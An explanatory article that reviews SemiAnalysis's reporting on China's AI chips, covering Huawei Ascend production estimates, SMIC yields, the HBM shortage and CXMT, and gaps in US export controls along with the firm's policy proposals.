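# SemiAnalysis on China's AI chips: Huawei Ascend production, Nvidia's China models and gaps in US export controls

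## What has SemiAnalysis reported about China's AI chips, and how has its verdict on export controls changed?

SemiAnalysis is a semiconductor research firm that Dylan Patel founded in about 2020. Since 2022, he and his colleagues have written a series of newsletter reports on how China gets AI chips, covering how many Huawei can make, which foreign parts go into them, what Nvidia sells in China, and gaps in US export controls. Part of each report is usually free, and the rest is behind a paywall. The firm also sells consulting, stock-market research and "industry models", which are running estimates of things like chip shipments and data-centre supply. Its customers include hedge funds, cloud companies and government agencies.

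In 2023 SemiAnalysis declared the US export controls a failure, but by 2025 it credited them with holding down China's output of AI chips. Judging whether the facts changed or the firm had been wrong requires some background on how companies make these chips, and on what the United States restricted and when.

### Logic, memory and yield

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculations. Beside it sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Logic and memory rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which moves data between them over thousands of very short connections. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the largest practical logic die at about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power place two or more logic dies in one package. The supply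 of the scarcest part limits how many chips can be finished.

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, but has relied on other companies to make the parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the world's leading contract manufacturer of logic chips. SMIC, its closest Chinese counterpart, is some years behind. CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker and the country's main hope for domestic HBM.

Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length, such as 7 nm or 5 nm, which no longer matches any particular feature on the chip. The number of transistors per square millimetre is a better guide. TSMC introduced its 7 nm process in 2018 and its 5 nm process in 2020. Leading manufacturers now print the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China cannot buy. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints its finest layers in several passes,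 each of which adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once, so a large die is likelier to catch one. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Take D = 0.14, a figure that SemiAnalysis reported for SMIC in 2023. A phone chip of 140 mm² then yields about 82%. A logic die of 665 mm², roughly the size Epoch AI gives for the two in Huawei's Ascend 910C, yields about 39%. The formula also leaves out parametric yield: some dies function but run too slowly or draw too much power to sell.

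### What the United States restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad rules in October 2022. They covered a chip only if it met both of two thresholds: 600 GB/s of data transfer to other chips, and a computing-power score of 4,800, which BIS calculates by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both, so Nvidia slowed the links between chips to 400 GB/s and sold China the otherwise similar A800 and H800. The same rules restricted equipment for Chinese factories making logic chips at about 14 nm and below, or comparably advanced memory.

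A year later, in October 2023, BIS dropped the data-transfer condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) explained in *Wafer Wars* that BIS also limited performance density, the computing score divided by die area, so that nobody could get round the rule by wiring together many small, efficient chips. The new rules also covered the lithography machines SMIC used for 7 nm, but only for factories that counted as advanced.

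Memory came last. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced controls on HBM, with full compliance due by the end of that month. SemiAnalysis has described the threshold in two ways, as anything more advanced than the HBM2E generation in 2025, and as HBM2E-equivalent or better in 2026. (The rules have moved again since. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.)

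### From "failed" to "effective"

SemiAnalysis was sceptical of the export controls from the start. Soon after the first rules, it judged in *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* that the bans "likely will not achieve their goals" because of loopholes and weak enforcement. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, September 2023) went further, with "US Sanctions Have Failed" in its headline. Huawei had just released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Chinese companies were still importing billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking equipment and had bought hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, which it calculated was enough for more than ten million H100-type dies a year, even at a 50% yield.

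Thirteen months later, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that "existing controls are effective but need continued updates and stronger enforcement". As evidence, they put China about five years behind in advanced logic, because SMIC shipped its 7 nm process in 2023 and TSMC shipped its own in 2018. In 2023, Patel and colleagues had compared the same two processes, concluded that SMIC was "at worst only a handful years behind TSMC", and cited that lag to argue that the controls had achieved little.

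Much of this first reversal seems to come from a change in the standard SemiAnalysis applied. In 2023 it judged the controls against Washington's stated aim of keeping advanced chipmaking out of China's reach, while in 2024 it asked whether China was moving more slowly than it would have without them. The two verdicts are compatible, because controls can slow China down without achieving that aim. New rules explain some of the rest. The October 2023 controls had blocked sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China, and by 2024 SemiAnalysis thought China had far fewer H100s than it wanted. It still described widespread evasion and said the controls were becoming less effective.

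By September 2025, SemiAnalysis's claim was about how many chips China could make. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) concluded that the controls had limited Chinese chip production, and that the limiting shortage was of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis had by then reversed two of the judgements behind its 2023 verdict.

The first concerned SMIC's yield. In 2023 Patel and colleagues called it good and dismissed talk of a 10% yield as nonsense. They reported a defect density of "about 0.14", roughly double that of TSMC's comparable processes. In 2025 Patel and colleagues called SMIC's 7 nm yields poor, and blamed immature processes, the export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. Die size explains much of the difference, because the 2023 evidence came from a phone chip, and a defect density that is respectable for a phone chip seriously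 lowers the yield of a die as large as an Ascend's. It does not fully excuse the 2023 report, which also predicted that SMIC would probably be making large AI dies within two years, while admitting in passing that parametric yield was unknown and mattered more. I think that prediction stretched thin evidence too far, rather than being a sound judgement that new information later overturned.

For memory, by contrast, a new rule did create the shortage. In September 2023 Patel and colleagues correctly observed that no rule limited the equipment for making HBM. China could also legally buy foreign HBM, and a month later Patel and colleagues reported that it had stockpiled millions of units from the Korean makers SK Hynix and Samsung. The December 2024 rule cut off that supply. The shortage would have been less severe if CXMT had been ready to make HBM. The October 2023 report described CXMT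 as "rapidly approaching" the ability to make it, but Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, still assumed that only about a quarter of its output of one current type of HBM would work. Epoch AI also identifies HBM as the main limit on Huawei in 2026.

The firm's more recent statements fall somewhere between its 2023 and 2025 positions. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) wrote that the controls "changed China's optimization problem rather than ending it", with SMIC still advancing but at rising cost. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) called themselves "strong believers in some restrictions" in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, but warned against a bill to limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

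### Two forecasts from 2023

SemiAnalysis's September 2023 report predicted that Huawei and SMIC would have "a true 5nm based chip in 2025 or 2026" if the restrictions stayed as they were. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make the chip on its next process, N+3, and said that a 5 nm process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre was possible without EUV. It estimated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of a 5 nm process, so the whole process would cost a little under 20% more, not counting any loss of yield.

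N+3 arrived on time in late 2025, in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 phones, but it was not a 5 nm process. The teardown company TechInsights took the chip apart, and its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that N+3 is much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. In SemiAnalysis's later teardown, Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about 13% below the 2023 yardstick and slightly above TSMC's 6 nm process. They class N+3 as a third generation of 7 nm and estimate that SMIC would pass 130 million only with a further process, N+4, which they describe as theoretical.

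The forecast has therefore missed on density, with less than a month of 2026 left. The authors have a fair defense, because Washington tightened the rules after September 2023 and their condition did not hold. They were right that SMIC could go beyond its 2023 process without EUV. It is less clear whether SMIC can do so at a good yield. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges".

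The other prediction was that China would have more than a million Nvidia chips of "A100 caliber or better" by the end of 2024. Whether it came true depends on whether one counts the H20, the model Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rules. According to a Bloomberg article reprinted by IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers, Nvidia sold an estimated one million H20s in 2024. With the hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s already delivered, the total is well over a million. But the H20 has less raw computing power than the A100, because Nvidia had to keep it under a computing threshold that the A100 exceeds. It does have more memory than an H100, which helps when running models for users. If the H20 is excluded, the public figures do not show whether China passed a million.

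That forecast held up because of the H20, though in October 2023 Patel and colleagues had concluded that Nvidia could not design another chip for China under the new rules. SemiAnalysis then broke the news that Nvidia had designed one.

### What the reports rest on

The strength of the evidence varies between reports. In 2023, Patel and colleagues judged SMIC's yield from "a few soft remarks" by sources in China, microscope images published by TechInsights, and posts on Chinese forums suggesting that phones with the chip performed alike. They called the defect figure alleged and some of the capacity numbers rumours, and conceded that "hearsay isn't enough on its own". The 2024 report used sources that outsiders can check, including satellite photographs of neighbouring factories, company accounts and equipment executives' statements to investors. It also acknowledged that SMIC's poor yields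 on large dies were a rumour. A year later, SemiAnalysis dropped the word "rumored" and described the yields as poor, but the free text gives no measurement to explain the firmer wording.

Much of the 2025 argument relies on the firm's own models. Patel and colleagues publish their totals for dies, memory stacks and finished chips, and say they assumed conservative yields, but readers of the free text cannot rebuild the totals from the inputs. They also cannot reproduce the November 2026 claim by Patel and colleagues that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, which rests on a model the firm sells. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) backed the smuggling claim in *No Red Flags* with public trade statistics, which are easier to check, though customs categories mix AI servers with ordinary ones.

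Patel told an interviewer, in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, that the firm has 90 people, many of them engineers and many others former hedge-fund staff. Brown, in *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, describes Patel as working across the "blurred lines between media, tech and investing". The firm has a commercial interest in its coverage of export controls, because investors who buy its data may hold shares in the companies the controls help or hurt, and its free reports advertise its paid models. It has also taken a side on policy. In 2023 it listed possible measures and said it was not advocating any of them in particular, but since 2024 it has argued openly for tighter equipment controls. None of this points to a consistent slant, because its clients include companies on both sides of the question. But striking headlines bring in subscribers,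 and the headline "Have Failed" claimed more than the report's evidence supported.

SemiAnalysis's findings are most trustworthy where a rival has examined the same hardware. The company now runs a teardown laboratory that competes with TechInsights, and Ahmad and Wagner criticised TechInsights for underinvesting in their first public report from the lab. The two companies nonetheless agree that N+3 falls short of 5 nm, a result SemiAnalysis published even though it contradicted its own forecast. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei has published a comparable measurement of yield.

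## How many Ascend chips can Huawei make, and what limits the number?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, which have one large logic die. They expected 653,000 of the 2025 chips to be 910Cs, which have two. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues called that number "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI later estimated 2025 output at 800,000, but it used several inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a fully independent estimate would be.

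Each 910C needs two working logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei had built up large stocks of foreign-made dies and HBM, and it relied on them in 2024 and 2025.

### Logic dies from TSMC

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, reported that Huawei got around US sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. (Sophgo said in 2024 that it had never done business with Huawei.) SemiAnalysis calls the resulting 2.9 million dies Huawei's "die bank" and said they were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. That estimate uses every die and allows for no losses in packaging, so the real number of chips would be lower.

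The price is plausible too. About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a standard wafer. If TSMC's defect density was half the 0.14 per cm² that SemiAnalysis reported for SMIC, about 63% of them would work. Huawei would then have needed some 58,000 wafers at roughly $8,700 each, a believable price for 7 nm wafers.

SemiAnalysis has revised its view of TSMC's share of Ascend dies. In October 2024 it called the volume from TSMC low compared with SMIC's. Six months later, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC had made the dies for the "vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs. They said that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples, and that every one contained TSMC dies. Epoch AI cites a TechInsights teardown of a 910C that found TSMC logic dies alongside HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

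Teardowns cover only a few chips, but the production totals also support the later view. SemiAnalysis counts 1.3 million Ascends for 2024 and 2025, which contain between 2 and 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have used at most 2.8 million dies, all of which could have come from the die bank.

Patel and colleagues also wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion" over the sales. Press reports that month described only a possible penalty, and neither TSMC nor the US government appears to have announced one since.

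### Can SMIC replace them?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out within nine months, but thought SMIC would have more than enough capacity to take over by then. They estimated that SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They wrote that at most 20,000 of these wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month".

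That cannot be right for dies of the 910C's size. At 80 dies a wafer, 20,000 wafers carry 1.6 million dies, and about 630,000 of them would work at the 39% yield implied by SemiAnalysis's 2023 defect figure. SemiAnalysis probably meant millions a year, because 630,000 a month is about 7.5 million a year. At two dies each, that is enough for nearly 4 million 910Cs, not far from its estimate that Huawei could make more than 5 million in 2026 if it had the memory.

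SemiAnalysis's figures for 2025 are also inconsistent. It expected SMIC alone to make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but elsewhere implied that all the available logic dies, from TSMC and SMIC together, would support only 1.175 million chips.

Their conclusion that logic is no longer the main limit still holds despite these errors, partly because Huawei has since changed the design. According to Epoch AI, the 2026 Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, down from 665 mm² in the 910C, probably to improve yield. At the 2023 defect density, 57% of the smaller dies would work. More of them also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield enough working dies for about 41 chips, compared with 16 for the 910C. Nobody has published a defect density for N+3, the process Epoch AI expects the 950 to use. But even if only 20% of the dies worked, making a million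 950s a year would take only about 6,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2026. SMIC also needs that capacity for other customers, including Cambricon and makers of phone chips, but there is plenty to spare.

### The HBM stockpile

Huawei has no comparable slack in memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chip companies, and Chinese customers bought the stacks and passed them to Huawei. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks in December 2024, after the HBM controls were announced but before companies had to comply. Washington had signalled the rule for months, which gave buyers time to prepare. The free text does not show how SemiAnalysis arrived at the shipment figures.

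The 910C has 128 GB of memory, in eight stacks of 16 GB. Thirteen million stacks would therefore be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, if Huawei received every stack and wasted none.

SemiAnalysis alleges that HBM continued to reach China in 2025 through a gap in US export controls. The controls banned HBM sold on its own but allowed chips that already contained HBM if their computing power stayed under a set limit. According to Patel and colleagues, CoAsia Electronics, the sole distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, supplied HBM to the chip-design company Faraday. Faraday then hired another company to package the memory with a cheap logic die, and shipped the result to China. Patel and colleagues called these shipments "technically allowed" but believed the buyers wanted only the memory.

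SemiAnalysis's main public evidence was that CoAsia's revenue jumped soon after the controls began. The jump alone does not show what CoAsia sold or where the goods went. SemiAnalysis quotes no response from CoAsia or Faraday in the free text. By September 2025 it believed the trade had stopped, because it had exposed the arrangement and CoAsia's revenue had returned to normal. But Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3, a newer generation, through third countries.

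### The forecast for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year, which would leave Huawei dependent on CXMT. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei's total output would fall from 805,000 chips to about 300,000 unless smugglers brought in more HBM.

A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches the number the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. Epoch AI calculated its total from the memory available for each version of the chip.

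| Memory | Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | SemiAnalysis's view in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | Unsuitable for leading models |
| Foreign HBM left from the stockpile | 910C | 280,000 | Gone by the end of 2025 |
| Further stockpile that smuggling in 2025 left unused | 910C | 150,000 | Excluded from the forecast |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | Enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs |
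| Newly smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 | Excluded from the forecast |

SemiAnalysis seems to have been right about Chinese HBM, but Epoch AI's figure is a poor test of this because it starts from SemiAnalysis's later estimates of CXMT's capacity. Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT reaches each year's capacity only in December, and that a chip is finished five months after CXMT starts the wafer. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters. The chip totals are similar, but the 950DT uses four HBM stacks and the 910C uses eight. The 240,000 950DTs therefore contain fewer than a million stacks, so CXMT's output in 2026 was probably below the 2 million that SemiAnalysis forecast.

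Patel and colleagues made their largest error about slower memory, which they judged "not suitable for the leading language models" using modern reinforcement learning, or for serving models on a large scale. Huawei solved part of the problem by making two versions of the 950. When a language model answers a request, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. This stage is called prefill. It then generates the answer piece by piece in the decode stage, which requires reading the model from memory repeatedly. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, half that of the 910C. It keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has 4 TB/s and can handle decode.

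In the introduction to their September report, Patel and colleagues had named "disaggregated serving" (running the two stages on separate chips) as a way Chinese companies were adapting to the controls, but they did not apply the idea to the memory shortage. Their objection still has some force, since the 950PRs make up half of Epoch AI's total but would supply less than a third of its memory bandwidth.

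It is not certain that the 950PR avoids HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory a proprietary type of HBM and has not said who makes it, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Epoch AI infers that the memory is closer to LPDDR, which is used in phones, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The figure of 750,000 comes from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's plans and is not a count of chips shipped.

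The second miss was the stockpile. SemiAnalysis's own totals suggested that some of it would survive 2025: the chips it counted for that year contain about 5.8 million stacks, less than half of the 13 million. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei and that 80% of packages worked. It subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025, which it puts at 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight:

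- Stacks that reached Huawei: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million
- Stacks used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million
- Stacks left for 2026: 2.8 million
- 910Cs they can supply: 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000

The answer depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. The remainder would supply 150,000 chips if that share is 70% and 410,000 if it is 90%.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 910Cs, reasoning that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled HBM, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. It estimates the amount smuggled from unusual revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result "highly uncertain and speculative". SemiAnalysis explicitly assumed no smuggling, so a fair comparison excludes these 150,000 chips and the 80,000 that use newly smuggled HBM. Without them, Epoch AI's estimate is still 1.27 million, about four times SemiAnalysis's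 forecast.

Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with a little under 600,000 for SemiAnalysis's 2025 figures. If Epoch AI is roughly right, Huawei's output of computing power rose by about half in a year when SemiAnalysis expected it to collapse, so weaker chips alone don't explain the higher total.

### How much HBM can CXMT make?

Once Huawei uses up the stockpile, its output will depend more on CXMT. Wang and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. They expected this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, when CXMT would have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity.

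Many of those wafers will be wasted at first. Wang and colleagues calculated their HBM3 yield of about a quarter by assuming that 35% of the DRAM dies would work and that 70% of the stacks would survive assembly. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter who put CXMT's yield for HBM3E, the next generation, at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

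The HBM shortage is also partly a commercial choice by CXMT. A worldwide memory shortage has raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that CXMT makes much more money on it than on HBM. CXMT also gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues point out that the prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing does not mention HBM, but they expect the Chinese government to press the company to make more of it anyway.

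The latest reports suggest CXMT is still at an early stage of making HBM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described it as making HBM3E in small quantities in August 2026. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One Reuters source said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. A month later, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If so, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026, especially as Huawei planned to release the 950DT only in the fourth quarter.

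Prices also suggest a severe shortage. Reuters reported in September that Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The price of the 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) had reported in August that no more 910Cs were available, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) described Huawei's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". These reports don't establish how many chips Huawei made, since strong demand can cause shortages even when output is rising.

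### Making up for weak chips with numbers

Huawei compensates for the weakness of each chip by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs across 16 racks with optical links, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. Patel and colleagues estimated that a 910C has about a third of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, but with more than five times as many chips, Huawei's system has almost twice the total. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but it draws 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much for each unit of computing power. Patel and colleagues thought China could accept this because it has abundant electricity. Memory is a bigger problem because each system needs 3,072 stacks of HBM, so the whole stockpile of 13 million stacks would be enough for only about 4,200 systems.

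Huawei remains far behind Nvidia in total output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make around a million a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

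Epoch AI expects memory to be less of an obstacle for Huawei by 2028. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and that ratio should fall to 11 in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, because its chips are improving faster. So more HBM would let Huawei build many more Ascends without bringing it much closer to Nvidia.

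## How did chipmaking equipment keep reaching China, and which rules does SemiAnalysis want?

SMIC relies on imported machines to make its chips, and gaps in the US rules have let it keep buying them. The rules ban a few of the most advanced machines, such as EUV scanners, from China altogether. For most other equipment, an exporter needs a licence only if the buyer is a factory that makes advanced chips or a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations it considers security risks. A factory that is off the list and says it makes only older chips can import almost any machine that isn't banned outright.

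In *Fab Whack-A-Mole* in October 2024, Patel and colleagues described how Chinese companies took advantage of this. They concluded that nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in China, and most of SemiAnalysis's proposals follow from that conclusion.

### Factories next door

SemiAnalysis's first example was a pair of SMIC factories joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. One building is on the Entity List and works on advanced logic. SMIC is allowed to import equipment for the other because that building officially runs only older processes. SMIC could send wafers across for any step that needs a machine it cannot buy for the first building, and then bring them back. Companies can also take delivery of machines at a warehouse and move them to any factory later.

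The track shows that SMIC could share its machines, but Patel and colleagues offered no direct evidence that it does. They still called the violations "egregious" and asked readers whether they believed that nothing crossed the bridge. Their suspicion is reasonable and may be enough for a regulator to refuse a licence.

Huawei built up a network of chip factories and suppliers, many of them not on the Entity List. Pengjin, an unlisted start-up making gallium nitride chips, was building its factory across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Another unlisted company, Pensun, had a new factory next to SMIC's in Shenzhen. Patel and colleagues found these neighboring factories in satellite photographs and argued that BIS could easily have done the same.

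SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. With SMIC and CXMT included, it would rank second, behind TSMC. More than half of the equipment came from US companies.

The total depends on which companies are counted as part of Huawei's network. Patel and colleagues called their chart of the network incomplete and did not explain how they assigned purchases to it. The network's existence is better established, since Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg and a US House committee had already described it. SemiAnalysis's two spending figures are also hard to reconcile. The first, $7.3 billion in 2024, up 27% from 2023, implies about $13 billion over the two years. But in September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had bought "over $9B" of tools to use in its own factories and to copy, without giving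 the period.

### Two other gaps

US companies could also supply China from factories abroad. Lam Research, one of the largest US toolmakers, could not ship China a US-made etching chamber needed for 2 nm transistors. According to Patel and colleagues, it could legally sell an advanced Chinese factory the same chamber made in Malaysia, provided no US persons helped make, sell, install or service it. They said this applied even to customers on the Entity List. Applied Materials and KLA, two other big US toolmakers, were using factories in Singapore in the same way.

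The other gap concerned memory. The 2022 rules covered DRAM according to its half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern, and CXMT's 18 nm process was included. In 2023 BIS changed how companies should calculate half-pitch, which put the same process a nanometre or two outside the controls. CXMT also renamed the process "19 nm". Patel and colleagues hinted that lobbying by Applied Materials, which had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT, might explain the rule change, but gave no evidence.

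### Buying before the rules arrive

Even a well-written rule can fail if buyers expect it and stockpile first. When Washington restricts a type of equipment, it usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies because their governments have their own export controls. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that those governments often matched the US rules six months late or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies placed rush orders for years' worth of machines. US suppliers lost the business, while Japanese ones charged extra for fast delivery. Many key suppliers were getting well over 40% of their revenue from China. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment because it expected to be added to the Entity List in 2024, but BIS never listed it.

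Japan and the Netherlands also lacked matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine could still reach China through a third country. The limits on 7 nm lithography machines applied only to advanced factories, so ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, could still sell its NXT:1980 scanners to other Chinese factories, including some of SMIC's.

### What SemiAnalysis proposes

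In 2023, SemiAnalysis listed 20 possible restrictions. A year later, Patel and colleagues made much more definite proposals. They wanted regulators to treat all Chinese chip factories as interchangeable and to presume that any imported machine was for restricted use until the buyer proved otherwise. They also wanted inspectors to return regularly after installation, because a factory can easily change what it makes after they leave.

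Patel and colleagues also wanted BIS to update the Entity List every month and check what stands next to each factory. But they called listing individual factories ineffective, and if machines can move freely between factories, such a list will always be incomplete. Monthly updates would at least shorten the time a new shell company has to buy equipment.

A countrywide ban on certain machines avoids that problem, but it only works if other suppliers join in. Patel and colleagues therefore asked allied governments to match US restrictions on both equipment and servicing. Limits on servicing also affect the machines China already has, including any it has stockpiled.

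The US rules were strict on AI chips and looser on the machines that make them, and they did not cover many of the machines' parts. China could not buy an EUV scanner, for instance, but no rule stopped the German company Zeiss from selling China the optics, the scanner's most important component. Patel and colleagues wanted to reverse that order, with the strictest controls on components. They thought controls on fewer than 100 components would be enough, including EUV optics, precision stages for masks and radio-frequency plasma generators.

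SemiAnalysis argued that a small amount of equipment supports much more production. A $2 billion factory for older chips makes more than $15 billion of chips over its lifetime, which go into more than $100 billion of electronics and vehicles. But US controls on components would not be enough by themselves. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that VAT Group, a Swiss supplier of critical parts, could keep shipping to China because Switzerland had no such controls.

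The 2025 proposals focused on the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues wanted BIS to add CXMT to the Entity List immediately and to control the companies that package its chips. To connect the layers of HBM, a manufacturer etches vertical holes through each DRAM die and fills them with metal. CXMT could still buy leading equipment for making these holes from Japan, and packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu were building capacity to make the holes and stack the dies. If BIS listed only CXMT, other companies could do the restricted steps for it.

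Finally, Patel and colleagues criticized TSMC's screening of its customers. They believed that even after the Sophgo affair, Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and 5 nm server processors from TSMC, which would free SMIC's capacity for Ascend dies. They said there was "ample evidence" of shell companies but published little of it in the free text.

### Lowering the US-content threshold to zero

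The most drastic proposal is to lower the US-content threshold, known as the *de minimis* rule, to zero. In October 2024, US end-use and Entity List controls applied to a foreign-made machine only if US-origin content made up more than 25% of its value. A $10 million Japanese machine with $2 million of US parts would be below that threshold, at 20%, so the seller could supply it to a listed Chinese factory without a US licence. With a threshold of zero, a single US part would bring the machine under US control.

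Patel and colleagues thought this would give Washington enormous power, because almost every advanced machine has some US content. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, uses US software, components or intellectual property in everything it ships. They expected that the United States could immediately stop Chinese factories from expanding, and that without foreign service, existing factories would be severely handicapped within six months, if they could run at all.

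They acknowledged four costs:

- Allies would resent Washington for restricting their companies, especially the Netherlands, where ASML is a source of national pride.
- China would retaliate severely, because its chip production would collapse in the short and medium term.
- Foreign toolmakers would try to remove US content from their machines. Patel and colleagues thought this practically impossible even in the medium term, since many machines run on Windows.
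- Toolmakers would lose the operating data that advanced machines send back to them. Chinese law already stops US companies from sharing such data with foreign parties, so they were unsure how much this would matter.

SemiAnalysis still concluded that if AI is going to transform the world within a decade, the zero threshold "must be applied". In its closing recommendations, however, it said only that Washington should consider the threshold for equipment going to Huawei's network. This narrower rule would provoke less retaliation, but BIS would again have to work out which companies belong to the network.

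### The toolmakers' objections

Toolmakers say controls cost them revenue they need for research. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla of California warned the Commerce Department that some companies risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues responded by citing the companies' financial results. In the two years after the first controls, US toolmakers' revenues stayed near record levels despite a downturn in the chip industry, and their gross margins rose. Applied Materials estimated that the rules had shut it out of more than 10% of the Chinese market, yet it grew faster than the equipment industry in 2023. Lam lost its largest Chinese memory customer but recovered within a year.

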